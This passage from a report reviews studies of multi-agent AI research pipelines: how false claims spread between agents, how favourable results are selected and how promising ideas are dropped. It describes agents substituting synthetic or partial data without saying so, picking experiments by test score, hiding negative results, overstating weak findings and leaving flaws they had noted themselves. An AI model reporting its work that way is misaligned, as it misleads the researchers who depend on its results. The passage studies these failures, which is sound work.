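Xie and colleagues also tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents, this time with a meaningful claim. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about moving to a new data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Several of the groups included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but that alone did not stop the error from spreading.

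In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached the whole group. When the error began with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A coordinator can therefore contain a worker's mistake, but the group has little protection from the coordinator's own mistakes. In ReasFlow, for example, a false assumption in the MetaAgent's plan would affect every other agent.

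These figures probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread. The notice was in the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to follow, so it was more like an order than another agent's claim. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, the rate at which it reached the final result was near zero in almost every combination of framework and task, although it was 47% in one. Claims worded to sound authoritative reached the final result far more often.

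An agent is probably more likely to accept a false research result than a bare claim, though less likely than if it were ordered to believe it. Nobody has told the writer agent to believe that the change adds 1.9 points, but the claim comes with a number, a log file and the analyst's approval.

Correcting an error also requires more rework as agents build on it. In one of the frameworks, Xie and colleagues corrected the claim at different steps and counted the rounds of work that already contained it. On average, there were 1.0 such rounds when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. These counts measure how much work someone would have to redo, but they don't show whether agents resist a late correction.

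### When later agents correct an error

In other experiments, later agents removed more errors than they added. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. They split every answer into single claims and gave each a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based partly on reference facts and partly on a judge model. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

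The team then matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next answer:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Error preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Error amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
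| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Corrections were almost five times as common as amplifications. But about a fifth of the claims were errors that the next agent kept, and some of the improvement came from deleting claims rather than fixing them. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains, as later agents also removed or distorted true statements.

It's also hard to separate the effect of the chain from the effect of the models in it. The answer counts and averages for each model imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last answer may be better because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims, whatever it reads beforehand. The final model clearly matters, because in a smaller comparison that varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3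 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). A single agent working alone scored 0.417, worse than all of these chains, so the chain may have helped too, but telling how much would require LLaMA's score on its own.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied agents that discuss their answers instead of working in a chain. Six agents, drawn from three models, answered 1,317 factual questions and read one another's answers for five rounds. In undisturbed groups, the rate of false claims in the last round was 0.94 times the rate in the first, so discussion removed slightly more errors than it spread. This ratio was 1.28 when one agent planted false claims in the first round and 1.12 when two agents planted matching ones. It was highest, at 1.45, when Jamshidi corrupted the component meant to verify claims.

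The way the agents were connected changed the result in the disturbed groups:

| Arrangement | Growth in false claims | Reproduction number | Cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.18 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 1.37 | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| A few highly connected hubs | 1.45 | 1.21 | 5.6 |

The reproduction number, another idea from epidemiology, estimates how many further adoptions each false claim causes. If it is below 1, the claim should die out. In the ring it was 0.86, but false claims still grew by 18%. Like the growth condition for the chain, the reproduction number ranked the arrangements, but its threshold did not reliably predict whether errors would grow.

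Both experiments used questions about established facts. An agent that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can correct it because it learned the right answer in training. But it can't tell from its training whether a new change to a training recipe adds 1.9 points. To recover from an error in research, an agent needs the original data or a fresh run, so agents probably recover less often than in these experiments unless the pipeline gives them access to the original data and a reason to use it.

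### Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

A good reason to use a group of agents is that, if they make mistakes independently, a majority will usually be right even when individual agents are not very reliable. If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time and their errors are independent, three or more will be wrong at once only 5.8% of the time, and all five only 0.03% of the time. Unanimous agreement would then be strong evidence that the answer is right. Xie and colleagues accept that groups filter out independent errors well, but they are concerned about errors that agents copy from one another.

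Agents can also make the same errors without copying each other, because agents that run on the same model have the same weights and training data. If the model learned a common misconception, every copy has it. Random sampling varies the wording and sometimes the answer, but when the model strongly favours a wrong answer, most of its copies will give that answer. Different role prompts give agents different tasks but add little knowledge. Models from the same family also share much of their training, so a newer version may repeat an older version's mistakes.

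Suppose that half of the errors in the five-agent example come from such a shared misconception. On 10% of questions all five agents are wrong together, and on the rest they make independent errors often enough to keep each agent's error rate at 20%. The results change as follows:

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 5.8% | 11.0% |
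| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The majority is still more reliable than one agent, but adding more copies can never bring its error rate below 10%. Unanimous agreement loses much more reliability. When all five agents agree, they are wrong hundreds of times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in Wen and colleagues' experiment are a group of this kind, as is any pipeline whose experimenter, analyst and reviewer all run on one model. A reviewer with the same blind spots may approve a mistake without copying it from anyone.

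The experiments offer only indirect evidence on the size of this effect. Jamshidi and colleagues compared their mixed chain with a single model that revised its own answers. Self-revision reduced the hallucination score from 0.418 to 0.371, while the mixed chain reached 0.272. This fits the idea that a second model catches errors the first would repeat. But the mixed chain also ended with LLaMA, whose answers had the lowest hallucination scores, so the difference may come from one better model rather than from mixing models.

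Using several models does not entirely remove the problem, because agents running on different models can still make the same mistake if they all read the same faulty summary. Jamshidi describes a state called diversity collapse, in which the agents' answers become more alike while the rate of false claims stays high. A system that treats agreement as a sign of quality would assign the most confidence to answers produced in this state.

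### Tracking where a claim came from

Agents can agree because they copied one another, so several proposed remedies record where each claim came from. Xie and colleagues built a "genealogy" layer, a program that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the graph, the layer lets it through. If a claim contradicts the graph, the layer returns it to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. The layer treats all other claims as uncertain and, depending on the setting, either checks them against outside sources or forwards them with a warning label.

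With this design, a claim that nobody has verified stays labeled "unverified" in the graph, even if five agents restate it. In the running example, the 1.9-point gain would keep that label as it moved from analyst to writer to planner.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three frameworks with planted errors. Its lowest-overhead setting kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs on average, and the strictest did so in 94%. Agents that only reviewed their own messages before sending them did so in 32%. But in LangGraph, with one type of planted claim, the lowest-overhead setting succeeded in only 58% of runs. Its 89% average also includes bare claims, which seldom spread even without protection, and excluding them lowers it to about 86%.

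The layer had to be able to block messages to be effective. When Xie and colleagues let it detect bad claims but not hold them back, the group avoided the final error in 3% of runs, about the same as with no layer (2%). Protection also requires more processing. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) for each usable, error-free result, compared with 21,000 for the setting that used the fewest.

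A research pipeline would probably get less from such a layer. Xie and colleagues verified uncertain claims using GPT-4o mini and their own knowledge base, but no knowledge base contains the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The layer could still label the result as unverified, but only a rerun or a check of the data could settle it. The design is also risky because, if the layer ever confirms a false claim, it will treat a later, correct claim as the contradiction and send it back.

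Jamshidi's defence tracks agents as well as claims. It gives less weight to agents whose earlier claims failed a check and disconnects those with too many failures. In groups with one planted source, it reduced the rate of false claims from 12.8% to 7.4%. Tracking past reliability helps less against the lucky measurement in the running example, because the experimenter agent did nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues go further and propose making every change of belief open to inspection. By "belief" they mean a stored commitment that guides what an agent does next, and they make no claim about what a model thinks. Their system would keep these commitments in a graph outside the model and record, for each update, what changed, which evidence supported the change, how reliable the source was and whether the update should spread to other agents. A component called a Cognitive Firewall would limit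 or reject updates that are very persuasive but have little evidence. An important part of the check is whether sources that agree are independent. They list false positives, scale and the difficulty of tying beliefs to evidence among the practical obstacles.

In the running example, such a system would trace all four statements about the 1.9-point gain to one training run and count them as one piece of evidence. It would not reveal that the run was lucky, because the code was correct, the output was real and the agents reported it accurately. But it would show agents that the claim rested on a single run, so the next step would be to repeat that run.

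## How favourable results are selected and unfavourable ones disappear

Tracing the 1.9-point gain back to its source would lead to one training run, but not to the other 19 in the same batch. A gain of 1.9 points means much less if it is the best of 20 than if it is the only one measured. Passing on the best run while omitting or playing down the others is selective emphasis, and an agent can mislead this way without inventing anything. FARS's check of a draft against the saved outputs would not catch this, because the best run's number is correct.

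### From 20 runs to one headline

Between running the experiments and writing the abstract, a pipeline has to choose which runs to analyse, which benchmark and measure to report, which result to put in the headline and which caveats to keep. Each choice can look reasonable to an agent that sees only the previous step's output.

Suppose the analyst reads the 20 measured gains and finds that only one change, with a gain of 2.1 points, passed the threshold. It sends that change on for further work and drops the rest, which is sensible on a limited budget. An evaluation agent then tries the change on three benchmarks. The gain appears on only one, and scores on the other two also vary more from run to run. The agent reports the benchmark with the clearest difference.

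The writer now has one change, one benchmark and one gain, so the gain becomes the main result. The draft abstract states that this gain comes from a single training run. An editing agent told to shorten the abstract cuts that statement because it reads like a technical detail.

A supervisor who looked at any one of these steps alone would probably approve it. The writer produced the paper without the analyst's information about the other 19 changes.

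### The chance of finding a gain that isn't there

In the running example, a change with no effect has a 95% chance of failing the test. If the noise in each run is independent, all 19 useless changes fail with a probability of 0.95^19, or about 38%. The chance that at least one of them passes is therefore

1 − 0.95^19 ≈ 62%

Each test has a 5% error rate, but a pipeline that runs all of them will more often than not find an improvement that doesn't exist.

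The change that really works adds 1 point, so it passes only if the noise adds at least another 0.64, which happens 26% of the time. In an average batch, 0.95 useless changes and 0.26 useful ones pass, so about 78% of the changes that pass are useless. The size of the measured gain hardly helps to tell them apart, because useless changes that pass show an average gain of 2.1 points, while the useful change averages 2.2 when it passes, more than twice its true effect.

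If the writer receives only the run with the 2.1-point gain, neither the writer nor a reader can know whether the pipeline tested one change or 20, so they can't correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests, 5% becomes 0.25%, and the threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.81 points, so a gain of 2.1 points would fail.

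The correction also makes the useful change hard to detect, because that change would pass the higher threshold only 3.5% of the time. Repeating the promising runs is better. If the pipeline runs a change four more times and averages only the new results, the threshold is 0.82 points. A useless change still has a 5% chance of passing, but the useful one now has a 64% chance.

Choosing among benchmarks gives noise more chances to produce a gain. If an agent measures every change on two benchmarks with independent noise and reports whichever result is better, the 62% rises to 86%. With three benchmarks it rises to 95%. Results on real benchmarks tend to be somewhat correlated, so the true increase would be smaller. Choosing a benchmark before seeing any results would cause no increase, even if the benchmark was a poor choice.

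### How two systems chose benchmarks, data and measures

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 make such choices in their own favour. Agent Laboratory is the team of agents with academic titles, and AI Scientist-v2 counts as a single agent under Akhbari's definition.

Both systems had to build a classifier for sequences of coloured shapes. A hidden rule decided which sequences to accept, for example those with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in the fourth position. Luo and colleagues invented this task so that no model's training data would contain good answers to it or popular benchmarks for it.

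**Benchmarks.** The team made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and listed them in random order. Each system had to pick four and could see the best previous score on each dataset. These scores were higher on the easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory picked benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. When Luo and colleagues removed the previous scores, it still took the first four 79.6% of the time. The system therefore showed no preference for easy benchmarks, but list order is not a scientific basis for choosing them.

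AI Scientist-v2 did prefer easy benchmarks, but only when it could see the previous scores:

| Difficulty of chosen benchmark | Previous scores visible | Previous scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

These figures come from the roughly one third of the system's 1,000 research ideas in each condition that named a benchmark. It's unclear whether the preference would make a new method look better, because easy benchmarks raise both its accuracy and the score it has to beat. The system also chose benchmarks before running any experiments, so it couldn't have picked one because its own method did well on it.

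Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems looked at the test data during training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times without telling it about the flipped labels.

Neither system looked at the test labels, but both sometimes changed the data. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71%, above the 70% ceiling, because it had tested on only part of the dataset. In another, it made up a synthetic dataset and recorded in its logs that this was for faster prototyping. Neither run's paper mentioned the change. AI Scientist-v2 used a subset or a synthetic dataset in five of its 20 runs. Three of those runs reached 100% accuracy and one reached 97.5%, well above what was possible on the real test. Only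 some of the resulting papers disclosed the substitution.

A writer agent that received only the 100% score would have a striking result to report and no sign that it came from the wrong data. Using a smaller dataset for a quick trial is normal practice, but reporting the trial's score as the study's result was an error.

Luo and colleagues also invented two equally valid measures of accuracy. In the shape-weighted measure, a correct answer on a sequence with four different shapes counts four times as much as one on a sequence with a single shape, and the colour-weighted measure does the same for colours. They then corrupted some test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. With corrupted colour labels, for example, a simple baseline scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted measure and 61.6% on the colour-weighted measure.

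A system that wanted to look good would report only the higher measure. The table shows what the systems did in ten runs of each condition:

| Listed first in the task | Lower measure | Agent Laboratory reported | AI Scientist-v2 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | shape only 100% | shape only 20%, both 50%, neither 30% |
| Shape | Colour | shape only 100% | both 40%, neither 60% |
| Colour | Shape | both 100% | both 60%, neither 40% |
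| Colour | Colour | shape only 30%, both 70% | both 70%, neither 30% |

Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure whenever the task listed it first, even when this made its results look worse. It chose the measure while planning, before it had any results. AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both measures, but in 16 of its 40 runs it used neither and substituted others, such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose measures to make its results look better.

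### Choosing the winner by its test score

The fourth experiment did show a bias towards favourable results. In machine learning, researchers normally use validation data to choose between versions of a method and keep the test data for one final measurement. If they choose by test score instead, the winner's score is too high for the same reason as in the running example. With five equally good versions and noise of 1 point, the best test score is about 1.2 points too high on average.

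Both systems have a component that compares finished experiments and picks the one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and selected five experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A component that relied on validation scores would pick the same experiment from both versions.

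| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. AI Scientist-v2 never picked the lowest-ranked experiment from the original sets, but picked it almost half the time once it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, though still far more than chance would explain.

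The reversed sets are unnatural, which may exaggerate the bias. An experiment with excellent validation results and a poor test result looks as if something has gone wrong, so a careful human might avoid it too. But that would not justify choosing the experiment with the worst validation score.

The experiment also shows that selection can happen even when the report is honest. The component picks the winning experiment, and the writer then describes it accurately and might even state truthfully that the method never trained on the test data. A reader would need the losing experiments to see the problem, and those are in the logs, not the paper.

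### What 800 complete studies left out

Luo and colleagues isolated single choices, while *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole studies. Its task collection, AutoResearchEval, appeared in August 2026 and contains 100 tasks based on published papers from seven scientific fields. Each task describes what earlier research had established and left unresolved, but withholds the paper's findings. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a numerical target.

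The team ran every task with eight combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools, files and working loop), for a total of 800 runs. In each run, a single agent did the whole study, from the idea to a review of its own report.

Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and grouped the failures they saw until no new ones appeared. This produced 45 failure patterns, sorted by research stage and underlying cause. A judge agent then labelled all 800 runs and found 12,712 instances, or about 16 patterns per run. Only 7.9% of the instances were engineering faults such as crashes and broken commands. The judge's mistakes affect the percentages.

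The patterns that concern reporting were among the most common:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw in its self-review but didn't fix it | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated its findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method didn't support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that differed from its code | 72.1% |
| Chose a measure that didn't reflect the research goal | 68.1% |
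| Left out a critical limitation | 62.2% |
| Noted contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
| Made a claim that no code or log supported | 60.5% |

The 78.1% is the closest figure to a rate of selective emphasis, but it covers both exaggeration and concealment, so it doesn't show how often an agent hid a negative result outright. The runs also had limits on time and processing, and an agent running out of either may skip checks it would otherwise make.

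In one run, the agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network and reported that the simple model's error was 8.2 times lower. It had given the simple model, but not the network, recent values of the quantity to forecast. Its own analysis showed that the most recent value was the most useful input.

Another agent compared two programs for detecting objects in images. On a scale where a usable detector scores well above 0.5, the standard version scored 0.015 and the new one 0.15. Neither worked, but the agent reported a "9.8× improvement". It wrote that the absolute values were low and that the relative comparison was the robust finding. Although the ratio was correct, a reader who saw only that figure would think the new detector was very good.

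A long list of caveats can also omit the important one. A report on why small businesses don't adopt new technology listed five limitations but left out that its main finding, a ranking of the obstacles, followed directly from weights the agent had chosen itself.

Stronger models invented fewer results. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Selective emphasis varied much less, and the 78.1% and 77.5% patterns were both among the ten most common for every combination. This is a reason to doubt that better models alone will solve the problem, although all eight models are older than the best models of late 2026.

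### Flaws that agents found and then left in

In the most common pattern in AutoResearchEval, the agent had already written down the problem with its result, which makes this pattern the hardest to explain as an oversight. In a study of heating and cooling demand, for example, an agent reported that a simple, interpretable model beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained about 8% of the variation in demand, and the agent itself had noted that more than 60% was typical.

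In its self-review, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken little work, but the agent did neither and began the abstract with the 22.4% figure. The warning was in the full report but not in the abstract, which may well be all that the next agent in a pipeline receives.

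Fei and colleagues' explanation is that a self-review is just more text. Nothing in these systems required the agent to change its report after writing one. They suggest that a system could block a report until either the result or the claim has changed. This could help if the agent has identified the flaw, but not if it failed to consider another hypothesis.

Fei and colleagues also argue that the deeper weakness lies in the models rather than the harnesses, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. The evidence for this is incomplete because no model ran in more than one harness. Six models ran in Claude Code, while Codex and Gemini CLI each ran one other model. The runs show that changing the model doesn't remove the patterns, but not how much a different harness would help. The researchers leave open whether a better arrangement of agents could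 solve the problem.

### Six agents and four research projects

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline with six separate agents to generate ideas, write hypotheses, plan experiments, evaluate the output, revise the project and outline the paper. All six used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The coding program Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. The agents chose which files to read from a shared folder.

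Three of the four projects failed:

| Project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Teaching game-playing agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners | Failed: the code was only a skeleton of the planned method and kept returning to an outdated library |
| Planning in an uncertain environment | Failed: a simpler method replaced the proposed one, and the test was so easy that the baseline also got a near-perfect score |
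| Training a model of an environment on what a vision model perceives | Failed: the program received zeros instead of real rewards, and the baseline was 95% below its published level |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules | Completed: the method didn't work, and the project became a paper about why |

In an online summary of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra describe agents that repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. The agents called outputs with an error of exactly zero, and runs with dummy rewards, "successful hypothesis validation". Drafts also described the work as the first of its kind when the results were statistically invalid.

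According to Trehan and Chopra, the false successes arose because the evaluators relied on report files written while the experiments ran instead of examining the raw logs. These reports already emphasised the positive signs, so an agent that summarised them faithfully would repeat that emphasis. Trehan and Chopra also suspect that training models to please users makes the models optimistic, but they did not test this.

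The evaluation agent sometimes caught problems. In the second project, it noticed that the proposed method had turned into something simpler and that the experiment had failed to test the hypothesis. In the third, it rated the implementation's fidelity as low and asked for a complete rebuild. In the fourth, however, a person had to point out that some of the output was degenerate.

That fourth project is a counterexample, because its unfavourable result was published. The agents had proposed to detect attacks by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much their meaning varied. When this failed, the revision agent changed the research question to why the method had failed. The paper reported that the method missed 85% to 98% of the attacks, and Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it.

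But this doesn't clearly show that the pipeline reports negative results honestly. The first draft still emphasised the positive aspects, and people toned down its claims. The revision agent also wrote the new hypotheses after the first experiment had failed. One of them predicted that the method would do worse than simple baselines on the same benchmark, so part of the new study probably confirmed what the agents already knew. Other hypotheses, about a different benchmark or different settings, were better tests.

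The study covers only four projects and doesn't count how often each failure occurred, so it can show how false successes arise but not how common they are. It also used models from 2025.

### Why NeuriCo's agents reported null results

*NeuriCo* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. In the NeuriCo system, agents review the literature, find data and other resources, run experiments and analyse the results. Over 20 weeks, the developers ran the system 180 times on more than 60 machine-learning ideas from a weekly community competition. They report that the agents were good at statistical analysis and honestly reported null results (those that show no effect), but conclude that the agents can't judge the quality of research.

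This seems to contradict the 78.1% in AutoResearchEval, but the two findings may describe different parts of a study. An agent can correctly report in its analysis that a difference is not significant, then overstate something else in the abstract. The study of heating and cooling demand contained both an accurate verdict and a misleading headline. A reader checking the statistical analysis and a judge looking for any exaggeration could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same run.

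The share of studies that omit an unfavourable result can be high even if agents report most of their unfavourable results. Suppose a study produces ten unfavourable results and the agent independently reports each one with a probability of 86%. The chance that it leaves out at least one is 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. AutoResearchEval counts studies rather than individual results, and NeuriCo's abstract gives no rate.

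The tasks differ as well. According to the software repository for ChicagoHAI's *NeuriCo*, the user supplies the hypothesis, for example that language models can distinguish causes from correlations. "No" is then a complete answer. In AutoResearchEval, the agent has to find its own hypothesis, method and measure, so it has more opportunities to move towards whatever works. Trehan and Chopra's pipeline was meant to produce a conference paper, and its evaluator had to decide whether the results contained enough insight to write one. That task gives an agent more reason to look for a positive finding.

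Giving agents a question from outside is probably not enough to stop them from selecting favourable results, though. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents received the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing resources and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World. The experiment covered only two papers, and their questions were more open than a single hypothesis.

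An honestly reported null result can also be uninformative. When NeuriCo's agents can't find suitable data or baselines, they create synthetic ones and go ahead with the experiment. If the synthetic data are too noisy, the noise will hide a real effect, and the agent will correctly report that it found nothing.

Selection can also favour a null result. One agent in AutoResearchEval generated synthetic data for detecting when a gripped object slips. An early version allowed 100% accuracy. The agent then made the signal much weaker, and when no model exceeded 85%, it announced that it had refuted its hypothesis. It considered whether the data might now be too difficult but dismissed the idea. The result would look like an honest negative to a reader, who would see no mention of the earlier version in which the hypothesis had held.

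## How promising directions are dropped too early

Premature dismissal means abandoning a hypothesis or a region of the search space on evidence too weak to rule it out. It is harder to notice than a false success, which may come to light when someone tries to use it. Nobody uses an idea that the pipeline has dropped, and later agents may not revisit it either. In the slip-detection study, an agent that read only the announced refutation would have no reason to try the idea again.

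A pipeline can neglect a good idea because its agents never propose it, give up on it after a weak or faulty test, or read a null result as proof that there is no effect. The agents may also keep working on whichever idea did best early on and never get to the others. An auditor can find failed tests in the record, but not ideas that nobody tried.

### One failed test of a good idea

In the running example, a pipeline that tests the useful change only once drops it about 74% of the time.

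A single failure is weak evidence. Before the test, each of the 20 changes has a 5% chance of being the useful one. A useless change fails 95% of the time and the useful one 74%, so the chance that a change is useful after it has failed is

(0.05 × 0.74) / (0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9%

The test should lower an agent's estimate from 5% to 3.9%. If the pipeline instead puts the change on a shared list of dead ends, it treats the chance as zero, and one unlucky run stops every agent from retesting the change.

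Suppose three agents keep separate lists and each tests all 20 changes. The chance that all three dismiss the useful change is 0.74³, or about 41%. But they also run 57 tests of useless changes, and the chance that at least one of those passes is 1 − 0.95^57, or about 95%. The agents would do better to pool their measurements, averaging the three gains for each change and applying a threshold of 0.95 points, which again gives a useless change a 5% chance of passing:

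| | Shared list, one test each | Three separate lists | Three pooled measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| The useful change never passes | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| At least one useless change passes | 62% | 95% | 62% |

Pooling finds the useful change nearly as often as separate lists do, without the additional false successes. Pooling works only if the agents share the measured gains, not just the verdicts.

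### Quick rejections in two open-ended studies

Agents often run weak tests. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, includes among its error types running an experiment on very few samples and failing to notice a trend in the results of a correct experiment. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found that systems usually check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely that the tested variable was the only difference. An uncontrolled difference can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

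Two case studies show how quickly an agent can run out of ideas this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the experiment in which the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected the agents' attempts at the same questions. Each attempt had a lead agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could delegate work to subagents. The budget for each attempt was $3,000 for model calls, and the time limit was 120 hours, later extended by 24.

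One agent had to design a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model for data in tables, has become inaccurate on new data. It considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Most of its experiments used artificial changes in the data. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed signals can't show that no signal would work. The agent's own reviewer had raised the same objection.

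The other agent studied whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods. The first gave some positive results in a quick test, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It later dropped its planned main finding when an early test gave a null result.

Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each quick rejection left them with a weaker one. David Africa, who reviewed the second agent's work, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

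The two agents reran experiments and added checks, but when their reviewers kept rejecting their papers, both added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting over. They could have given the question to a fresh subagent with no information about the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents this way. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went to trying hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate at a larger scale, and its experiments were again too small.

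These studies provide good evidence that the agents rejected ideas for weak reasons. They don't show that the agents missed a discovery, because nobody knows whether the rejected approaches would have worked. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative conclusion. The researchers disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early belief.

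### Null results read as proof

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall et al., November 2026) found the same error in a much larger group. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, sharing a preprint server and a chat workspace. The project had grown from one laboratory to five and then to 35 (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined language models small enough for others to rerun the code.

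An agent can report a null result openly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The agents had less reason than usual to hide negative results, because other agents cited them as often as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. But of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

In the running example, suppose a single run of the useful change shows a gain of 0.3 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the measurement, extends from about −1.7 to 2.3 points. An agent can correctly write that it found no significant improvement, but not that the change doesn't help, because the interval includes the true effect of 1 point and effects twice as large.

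Showing that a change is useless takes more runs. If a change truly adds nothing, an agent with seven runs of it could rule out a 1-point gain about 84% of the time (using a one-sided 95% bound). A pipeline could require such a test before permanently dropping a direction.

Some of the failed tests in the Society project did not measure the hypothesis. In one case Maier describes, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (which a server returns when it receives too many requests) as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A later agent that trusted the plot might have given up on self-improvement because of these server errors.

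### Ideas that no agent proposes

Better testing doesn't help if a promising idea never reaches the experimenter. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists judged research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that answer without first reasoning step by step produced a narrow range of ideas. Reasoning models covered a wider range, so this problem may be smaller in recent pipelines. But no model proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect, unless prompted. Human scientists proposed null hypotheses more freely.

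The Society project also produced few new methods. Maier reports that 76% of 166 human papers on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills) proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agents' 125 main studies on the same subject. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a solution. The human papers had already been accepted at major conferences, so the gap between the agents and typical human researchers is probably smaller.

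### Crowding around an early leader

When agents can see which idea is ahead, they may all start working on it. In the running example, the useful change has the highest measured gain of the 20 only about 23% of the time. If every agent switches to the change with the highest gain after one round of tests, they will usually all be working on a change that does nothing.

The Society project tested this effect in controlled trials. Maier reports that agents able to see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring, but gives no figures for the size of the effect.

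*Athanor* (2026) describes a similar case in which four agents had several days to improve a language model through further training. All four chose the same collection of training examples early on, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. No agent ran a controlled comparison between this collection and another source. Of the 447 datasets available, the agents looked at 43 and used 27.

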